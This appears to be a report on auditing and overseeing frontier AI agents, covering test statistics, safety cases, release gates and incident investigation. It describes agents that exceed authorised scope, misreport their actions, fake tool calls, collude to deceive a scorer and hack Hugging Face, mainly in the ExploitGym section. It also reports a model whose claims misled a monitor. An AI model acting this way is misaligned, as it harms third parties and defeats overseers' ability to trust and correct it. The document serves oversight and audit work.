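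If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can work out the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate | Violations a day at a million tasks |
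| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The formula assumes independent tests, and auditors often break that assumption by running the same scenarios many times. An agent that leaves a user's passwords alone on the first run will probably leave them alone on the second, so the second run adds little evidence. A standard correction for this is:

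effective sample = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Suppose the auditor's 3,000 tests were 100 scenarios run 30 times each, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample is 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 194, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. If the auditor had instead written 1,000 scenarios and run each three times, the same 3,000 runs would have given an effective sample of 1,500 and a bound of 0.2%.

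The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and clean results can't confirm it, because the correlation can be measured only when some runs contain violations. An auditor could estimate it from an earlier model that did commit violations, or report the bound for a range of correlations. In this example, a correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of about 0.4%, and 0.9 gives 2.7%.

### Errors by the grader

An AI judge usually reads the transcripts, and it makes mistakes. Suppose ten of 10,000 transcripts contain a violation, a true rate of 0.1%. A judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts will flag nine violations and about 100 clean transcripts, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. An auditor who reported the flags unchecked would give a violation rate of 1.09%, and the agent would fail a 1% limit even though its true rate is a tenth of that.

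The auditor could correct the figure arithmetically:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the right inputs, this gives 0.1%. But if the auditor thinks the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is 1%, the answer more than doubles, to 0.21%. Having a person read all 109 flagged transcripts is safer and takes a few days at most.

Missed violations are harder to deal with, because nobody reads the transcripts the judge fails to flag. The auditor can measure the judge's catch rate by adding transcripts with known violations. If the judge catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate is probably between about 82% and 95%. The planted violations should resemble the ones the auditor fears, since a judge that detects deleted files may miss an agent reading someone's bank records.

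### Forecasting rare failures

Few auditors can run three million tests of an agent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to predict rare failures from far fewer tests. The method estimates how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, called its elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether it caused one. A prompt that gets a refusal ten times in a row may still get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts.

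Small probabilities add up across many prompts:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 people each send a prompt with a one-in-10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. But much of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective prompts, so the forecast is based mainly on those.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues expected, from the statistics of extreme values, that −log Q(n) would shrink by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Using natural logarithms, −log Q(n) has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be 3.1 at 10,000 prompts and 2.0 at 100,000, or probabilities of about 4.6% and 13%. An auditor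 whose worst prompt so far worked 1% of the time could therefore warn the developer to expect one in 100,000 to work about one time in eight.

The researchers fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the most effective of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts did so in 72%.

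They also forecast whether some system prompt would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. Auditors most need forecasts for the questions where no prompt in the sample had yet made the model prefer the bad answer, and on those the error was 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method.

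A developer can use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten to decide where to add safeguards, but such a forecast is too rough to establish whether an agent meets a 0.1% limit. Forecasting would also take a lot of computation for agents. In most of the experiments, the researchers read the probability of one particular answer directly from the model in a single calculation. An agent's violation may take dozens of actions to develop, so the auditor would have to run each scenario hundreds of times. When Jones and colleagues used repeated sampling, they drew at least 100 short answers for each of 10,000 prompts.

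The method also assumes that the prompts in the sample come from the same source as those in real use, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and users give agents new kinds of work. The largest simulated deployments had about 1,000 times as many prompts as the sample, whereas real systems handle billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue at that scale, but checking it would have cost too much.

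### Whether the test measures the right thing

Both the upper bound and the forecast are useless if the test measures something other than respect for the user's limits. Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues examined construct validity in 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They warn that a weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it claims to measure can mislead policymakers as well as researchers, and they provide a checklist for benchmark designers.

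Authorised-task tests have an obvious weakness of this kind, because a clumsy agent can look obedient. Suppose each of two agents runs 100 times in a folder that contains the only copy of a user's passwords:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which it finds the passwords | 20 | 100 |
| Runs in which it deletes them | 10 | 20 |
| Violations per run | 10% | 20% |
| Violations per opportunity | 50% | 20% |

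Agent A scores better per run only because it rarely finds the file. If its developer makes it more skilful but no more careful, its violation rate could rise to 50%. An auditor should report both rates, since the first describes the current agent and the second gives some warning about its successor.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical check. Several tests of the same quality should produce scores that rise and fall together, which is called convergent validity. They should also be distinguishable from tests of other qualities, which is discriminant validity. The simplest model of this treats each score as the sum of a hidden quality and an error:

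score on test j = λⱼ × F + error

F is the hidden quality, and λⱼ measures how strongly test j reflects it. If the scores are on a common scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λ values. Tests with λ values of 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore have a correlation of 0.56.

To apply this to the authorised-task criterion, two teams could write their tests separately and compare the results with a test of coding skill. If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.6 with each other but at 0.8 with coding skill, the teams' tests would probably be measuring skill more than obedience. But there are few frontier models, and with only twelve, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.87. It would be more practical to run the test on agents whose behaviour the tester already knows, as Qu and colleagues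 did with their scripted cautious and reckless agents.

### How much assurance an audit provides

The 95% confidence level of an upper bound accounts only for chance in the sample. The calculation assumes that the developer handed over the right model, the model didn't behave better because it recognised the test, and the company isn't running a less restricted agent elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far an auditor has checked such assumptions.

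| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Main access | Black-box access to several versions, plus some documents | Grey-box access, samples of logs, compute records and staff interviews | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process | Tamper-evident records of all computing, plus unannounced inspections |
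| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware | Entirely new ways to evade checks |
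| Example of a conclusion | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Compute records show no undeclared training run above an agreed size | Hardware checks confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on retraining |
| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
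| Ready, as of January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels measure confidence in a conclusion, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't count AAL-1 as an audit, because the auditor accepts so much of what the company says without checking it.

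The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they help show what an auditor can afford. If one run of an agent cost a dollar, three million runs would cost at least five times as much as an entire AAL-1 audit. An auditor with that much money would often do better to spend part of it on checking the company's logs to confirm that the right system is being tested, because a few thousand tests of that system are more useful than a few million of the wrong one.

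Some work in 2026 came close to AAL-2. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and included interviews and internal data. But an AAL-2 auditor would reproduce a sample of the company's tests, whereas METR relied on Anthropic's records of how its unreleased models had performed. Apollo's work at OpenAI is expected to last four months, though OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. An auditor should therefore name a level and list the checks it completed, because a long engagement with good access can still omit an important one.

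The forecast for AAL-2 assumed investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. There was still no standard for a full audit in September 2026, so the forecast was too optimistic about at least one of these. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay, so the arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture would not qualify. Brundage and colleagues concede that a sceptic who expected the company to cheat whenever it could would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 for such cases, including a possible safety agreement between the United States and China, and borrowed from the verification of arms-control treaties.

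A company may refuse to provide evidence the auditor needs. Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference if the company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. For example, an auditor who can't see the logs of internal agents shouldn't assume that the logs are free of problems.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence into one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines its purpose as showing that the system is safe enough for the conditions in which people will use it. It has four parts, which for a coding agent might look like this:

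- **Scope:** one version of the agent, in one product, with a particular monitor.
- **Objective:** no more than one critical violation per million tasks.
- **Argument:** the model rarely attempts a critical violation, permission checks block most attempts, and the monitor stops most of the rest before they do harm.
- **Evidence:** tests of the model, the permission checks and the monitor.

This structure offers a way round the need for three million clean tests. Suppose the model attempts a critical violation in 0.1% of tasks, the permission checks fail to block 10% of attempts, and the monitor misses 1% of those that get through. If these failures are independent, the overall rate is:

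0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

The auditor can test each part with thousands of runs instead of millions. But the argument depends heavily on the parts failing independently, and the incidents of 2026 give good reason to doubt that they do. Claude Mythos 5's written claim that its real targets were simulated also misled the monitor that read it, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. If the monitor in the example also missed 99% of the attempts that reached it, about one task in 10,000 would end in a critical violation. At a million tasks a day, that is 100 critical violations a day instead of the one claimed in the safety case.

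A reviewer should look for a single cause that could defeat several safeguards at once. When the safeguards include a monitor, the best test would use attempts that have already fooled the model and measure how many the monitor catches.

Safety cases also change what happens when evidence is missing. A weak test helps a developer that releases a model unless a test finds something wrong, but if the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, a weak test leaves its argument incomplete. This only works if someone independent examines the case, because the developer usually writes it and chooses the evidence. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report led the company to correct what it had said about training.

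OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It says AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. That is a fair account of the difficulty, but it also means that a document called a safety case may be far less rigorous than what an aircraft engineer would call one.

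### What should stop a release

Safety frameworks mostly tie release decisions to dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. A model that reaches either threshold can therefore still be released. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. The decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which is much harder to judge than a capability score.

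OpenAI had planned to release an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because of how the model behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes two evaluations on which it did worse than GPT-6 Astra, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

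The first of these is close to the authorised-task criterion. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The second evaluation makes the first more worrying, because a user can't correct an agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did. OpenAI gave up a planned launch over these results, which is good evidence that behavioural tests can affect a major commercial decision.

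Jain explained the decision largely by comparing the model with its predecessor. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last one is easy to apply and catches large regressions, but it accepts whatever the previous model did as the standard. It also works poorly for rare violations. A tester would need about 430 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of noticing that a violation rate had doubled from 5% to 10%, and about 23,500 to have the same chance of noticing a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

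A fixed limit avoids the first problem and makes the uncertainty easier to see. Suppose the limit is 1% and the auditor has 1,000 independent runs, with a 5% risk of error in each direction:

| Runs with a violation | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | The rate is below 1%, and the agent passes |
| 5 to 15 | The evidence doesn't settle the question |
| 16 or more | The rate is above 1%, and the agent fails |

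The middle row matters most in practice. After nine violations in 1,000 runs, the release should wait until more runs settle whether the true rate is below the limit. A developer under pressure to launch will be tempted to treat that result as a pass because 0.9% is below the limit. A confirmed critical violation should also stop the release, whatever the overall rate, until the developer has found the cause and the agent has passed new scenarios designed to provoke the same fault. An unexplained refusal to provide evidence that the safety case relies on should stop the release too.

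The auditor and the developer should agree in writing on these rules, and on a rule about repeated attempts, before anyone sees the results. An agent whose true violation rate is exactly 1% has only about a 3% chance of passing the test in the table. If the developer tests ten slightly different versions, each with that same violation rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 25%. Nothing suggests that luck explains why OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after holding back GPT-6.1, but a report on any replacement model should state how many versions the developer tested and whether the scenarios were new.

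OpenAI has since made safety reviews a condition of moving a model forward. It had already introduced what Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before wider use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out three stages, and a model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move to the next. EconoTimes describes the evidence involved:

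- **Research:** teams of OpenAI's models try to escape the isolated environment or reach the internet, which tests whether it can contain a new model.
- **Use by employees:** before this stage begins, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.
- **Public release:** OpenAI runs further safety tests and examines alerts from employees' use, and outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

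The order is sensible because each stage provides evidence for the next. Alerts from employees' use are especially valuable because they come from real work rather than staged scenarios. But an agent can do serious damage inside the company before anyone considers a public release, so the review before employees get access needs standards at least as strict as those of the final review. OpenAI says stronger evidence requirements slow its releases. Its rules would be more convincing if it also published the results that would make a model fail each review.

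OpenAI still applies these rules to itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. This oversight has had some effect. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for non-profit control of OpenAI, cites court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such a decision. A company that can set its own standard can also lower it when a competitor releases a better model, and users couldn't tell unless the standard was public.

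## Testing after release and investigating failures

The evidence behind a release decision describes the system as it was when last tested. Auditors therefore have to keep testing the live product, and somebody has to investigate its failures.

### Why a sound audit expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Ordinary changes can cause this. An update alters the model's weights, or a new tool lets an agent do things the auditor never tested. If the developer loosens a filter because it blocks too many harmless questions, the audit report no longer describes the safeguards in use. A product can also become riskier without any change by the developer, for example when a hospital starts using a coding agent on the software that schedules its patients' medication.

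A model may change after release without outsiders knowing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The researchers tested one model twice, two months apart, through the same developer interface and under the same name, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Suppose an auditor tests a coding agent against the authorised-task criterion and finds three violations in 1,000 independent runs, which is good enough to pass a 1% limit. The conclusion might read:

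> Version 4.2 of the agent exceeds the user's authority in fewer than 1% of tasks, with 95% confidence. This conclusion applies for one year, or until any of the conditions below fails.

| Condition | How to check it | A change that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights match the recorded hash | Software on the developer's servers compares them daily | The developer compresses the model |
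| The agent can edit files and run code but can't send messages | The auditor reads the log of tools and settings | The developer adds email |
| The agent must get permission before deleting anything | An automated test tries a deletion every day | The developer makes permission optional |
| At least 95% of tasks are software work | The developer reports a monthly breakdown of use | Customers start using the agent for bookkeeping |

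Six weeks later, the developer connects the agent to email. The hash still matches, and the agent may be as careful with files as before. But none of the auditor's scenarios included an email account, so there is no evidence about whether the agent would forward a confidential document to get a question answered. From that day, the audit's conclusion applies only to customers who leave email off. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole audit, since about 300 runs without a failure on new email scenarios would support the same 1% limit for the new feature.

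### When to test again

A company's safety culture changes slowly, while its product settings may change every day. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine periodic reviews, reviews after particular events and continuous monitoring. A schedule for a frontier developer might look like this:

| Check | When | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep review | Every year | Governance, security, safety culture and interviews with staff |
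| Triggered review | Before a new model, a new tool or a weaker filter goes live, and after a serious incident | Whatever the event could have affected |
| Automated monitoring | Every day | The live product's behaviour, its settings and how people use it |

The auditor and the developer should specify in advance what will trigger a review. If the rule requires a review for "significant" changes without defining the term, the developer will have to decide what is significant, usually when it is in a hurry to launch.

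Automated monitoring detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. Suppose the monitor gives the coding agent 300 fresh scenarios every night and raises an alarm at five or more violations. If the true violation rate stays at 0.3%, the monitor will raise a false alarm less than once a year on average. If the rate jumps to 2%, the alarm will sound on about seven nights in ten. But a rise to 1% will set it off on fewer than one night in five, so the agent could exceed its limit for days before anyone noticed. Adding up each week's results would catch most rises of that size.

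### Testing the product people use

Most people use a chatbot through an app or a website, but researchers more often use the developer interface (API), which lets a program send a model thousands of questions. The website may add its own instructions, filters and memories of earlier chats. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper about health questions, explains that researchers can imitate some of these features but can't fully reproduce the website, partly because companies don't document all of them.

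This difference caused a dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search, and described it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The researchers asked about 63 close races, using wording copied from popular Google searches, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

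In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

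Anthropic told NPR in November that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the Copilot figure may be out of date.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because product features can matter a great deal for voting questions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a plan to display voting locations and registration rules inside ChatGPT, using information from a partner organisation. A test through the developer interface could miss that display. In its own tests, Anthropic used more than 600 election prompts and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, respectively. A model without web search would rely on its training data, which may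 predate the current rules. But a model can search the web and still give the wrong deadline, so these percentages don't show that Claude's answers were right.

A model can also look better through the developer interface than on its chatbot website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and adjusting the settings didn't reliably close it. Part of the gap may come from the websites running slightly different models, since companies don't reveal exactly which version answers. The researchers also turned off web search or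 told the model not to use it, so their study doesn't show how much search would have helped Claude with voting questions.

Whether a model behaves worse through the developer interface or on the website can differ even between two models from the same company. In 20-turn conversations, Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, from ChatGPT-4o through the developer interface as on the website. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. An auditor therefore can't test through one route and apply a standard correction for the other.

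Anthropic and the non-profit could settle their disagreement by sending the same questions through both routes on the same day. If Claude's true error rates on the two routes were 33% and 20%, sending fewer than 200 questions through each would have about an 80% chance of revealing the difference. Larger tests of a website are harder to run. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid setting off the companies' defences against bots. A developer that wants outsiders to test its real product should give them a permitted way to do so at scale.

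### Approving changes in advance

If every change voided an audit, developers would have to delay useful improvements or ignore the rule. Makers of medical devices that use machine learning faced a similar problem, because a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and can later make the listed changes without asking again. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, describes three parts:

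1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

For example, the plan for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the new version still detects at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. The manufacturer couldn't use the plan to make the program look for tumours, because that would change what the device is for.

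An AI auditor could use the same method for limited changes to a named product. For the coding agent, the auditor might approve a compressed model or a reworded system prompt in advance, as long as the new version passes 1,000 fresh scenarios under the original rules. The developer could then release the update the same day and send the auditor the results.

The method would work badly if a developer applied it to a whole general-purpose model. A stroke detector has one intended use, whereas people use a frontier model for everything from tax advice to chemistry. Doctors can eventually confirm whether a patient had a stroke, but many of the questions people ask a chatbot have no agreed correct answer. A general-purpose model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which a stroke detector doesn't do. And a new training run may give a model dangerous abilities that nobody thought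 to list in the plan. New training runs and new tools should therefore still trigger a review.

The FDA's plans also have legal force. A manufacturer needs new authorisation to make a significant change outside its plan, while an AI developer that breaks a voluntary plan loses only its auditor's approval.

### Reports from outside researchers

Some people who find faults in a released system have no contract with its developer. In 2023, researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output pieces of its training data, including personal contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

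Other researchers may be afraid to look for failures. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research. Rules against misuse often forbid trying to get past a safeguard, which a researcher must do to test it. The company could suspend the researcher's account or sue. The paper therefore proposed that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules. A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account from suspension, perhaps with a university or another independent body vetting applicants.

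*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw besides security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer affected. The shared system matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. A standard form would also help with disputes like the one over Claude's voting answers, if it recorded the model version, the date, how the tester accessed the model and how often the fault appeared in repeated attempts.

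Developers have adopted parts of this. Many promise legal protection for security research, and some pay researchers who find particular safety failures. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a set of dangerous questions. Google's AI bug programme of October 2025 excluded jailbreaks and told people to report them with the feedback button in its products. None of these offers would have paid a researcher who found that a chatbot gives Spanish speakers the wrong election date.

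Companies can reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established good practice, and want to ensure that someone remains liable for harm. For example, someone who extracts one record to prove that a leak exists and reports it promptly would keep the protection, but someone who downloads the whole customer database would lose it.

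### The attack on Hugging Face

Some failures are too complicated to explain in a bug report. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how about 700 of them came to attack a real company.

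ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and that other agents could read the folders' names. It created a folder whose name was a request for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

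Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so an agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents worked together on ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and some gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

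The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's server reveal files, and another agent gained the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's machines. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of the transcripts found a few agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none that did. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

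OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage of the package store, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the store, which erased the messages on it. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving each other messages again. A triggered review should have kept those tests paused until OpenAI had confirmed that agents could no longer communicate through the store.

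### What the investigators could establish

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

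METR checked whether OpenAI had supplied enough evidence by picking messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. The first 285 or so transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and most of the rest to a probable author. Any auditor who depends on a company's records could use a similar test.

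However, at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool calls, showing one command when the agent had run another. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but more skilful fakes would be harder to detect.

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of Sol. Sol made mistakes and sometimes described malicious acts too charitably. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. It would have been useful to have another developer's model check the transcripts too, if OpenAI had been willing to share them with it.

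The report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did and how they explained it to themselves, but we can't tell from it whether something similar will happen again. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training and whether OpenAI's remedies would work, as well as the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR had previously called for independent investigators to answer most of these questions, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

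### How aviation investigates accidents

After a plane crash in the United States, the law allows National Transportation Safety Board investigators to enter the site, take the wreckage and demand documents and testimony without the airline's permission. The board is independent of the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. By contrast, METR's team needed OpenAI's permission to enter, and OpenAI decided which data to provide.

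Airliners also carry flight recorders, which collect evidence before anything goes wrong. After an accident, the operator must preserve the recordings and wreckage until the board takes custody of them. OpenAI's transcripts didn't record the time of each action, so METR had to estimate it from clues such as an agent looking up the date. Resets of the agents' working environments had also erased evidence of some activity. A developer could create something like a flight recorder by copying every action, with its exact time, to storage that agents can't reach. It should also keep the model in a form that investigators can run, so that they can test their explanation of its behaviour in a sealed environment.

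The Safety Board publishes its findings, including the probable cause, and much of the factual evidence. It withholds some material, such as cockpit audio, but can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. These redactions damaged the report much less than Anthropic's damaged METR's assessment later in the year.

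Airlines and manufacturers help with the board's investigations because they know their aircraft best, but the board writes the conclusions. Its reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording. An AI investigator would benefit from both rules. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and editing choices, although it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this because it would not need an invitation.

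Legal powers are of little use if the investigator never hears about the accident. An AI agent can misbehave inside a company without anyone outside noticing, whereas a plane crash is hard to hide. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's frontier AI law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that the state still has work to do, including getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

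## What laws and governments now require

As of December 2026, no US law in force requires a developer to let outsiders test or audit a frontier model. The federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. Illinois has enacted the first law that will require outside audits, starting in 2028. The European Union already requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, and most of the large developers have signed a code that also calls for outside evaluators.

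| Date | What begins |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53: safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act, and the parts of Illinois's SB 315 on registration, new models and incidents |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's safety frameworks and annual audits, and California's deadline for deciding who qualifies as an independent verification organization (IVO) |
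| 1 January 2029 | California's ban on unregistered AI auditors |

### Safety policies that developers must publish

The laws in California, New York and Illinois have the same basic design. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws in detail.

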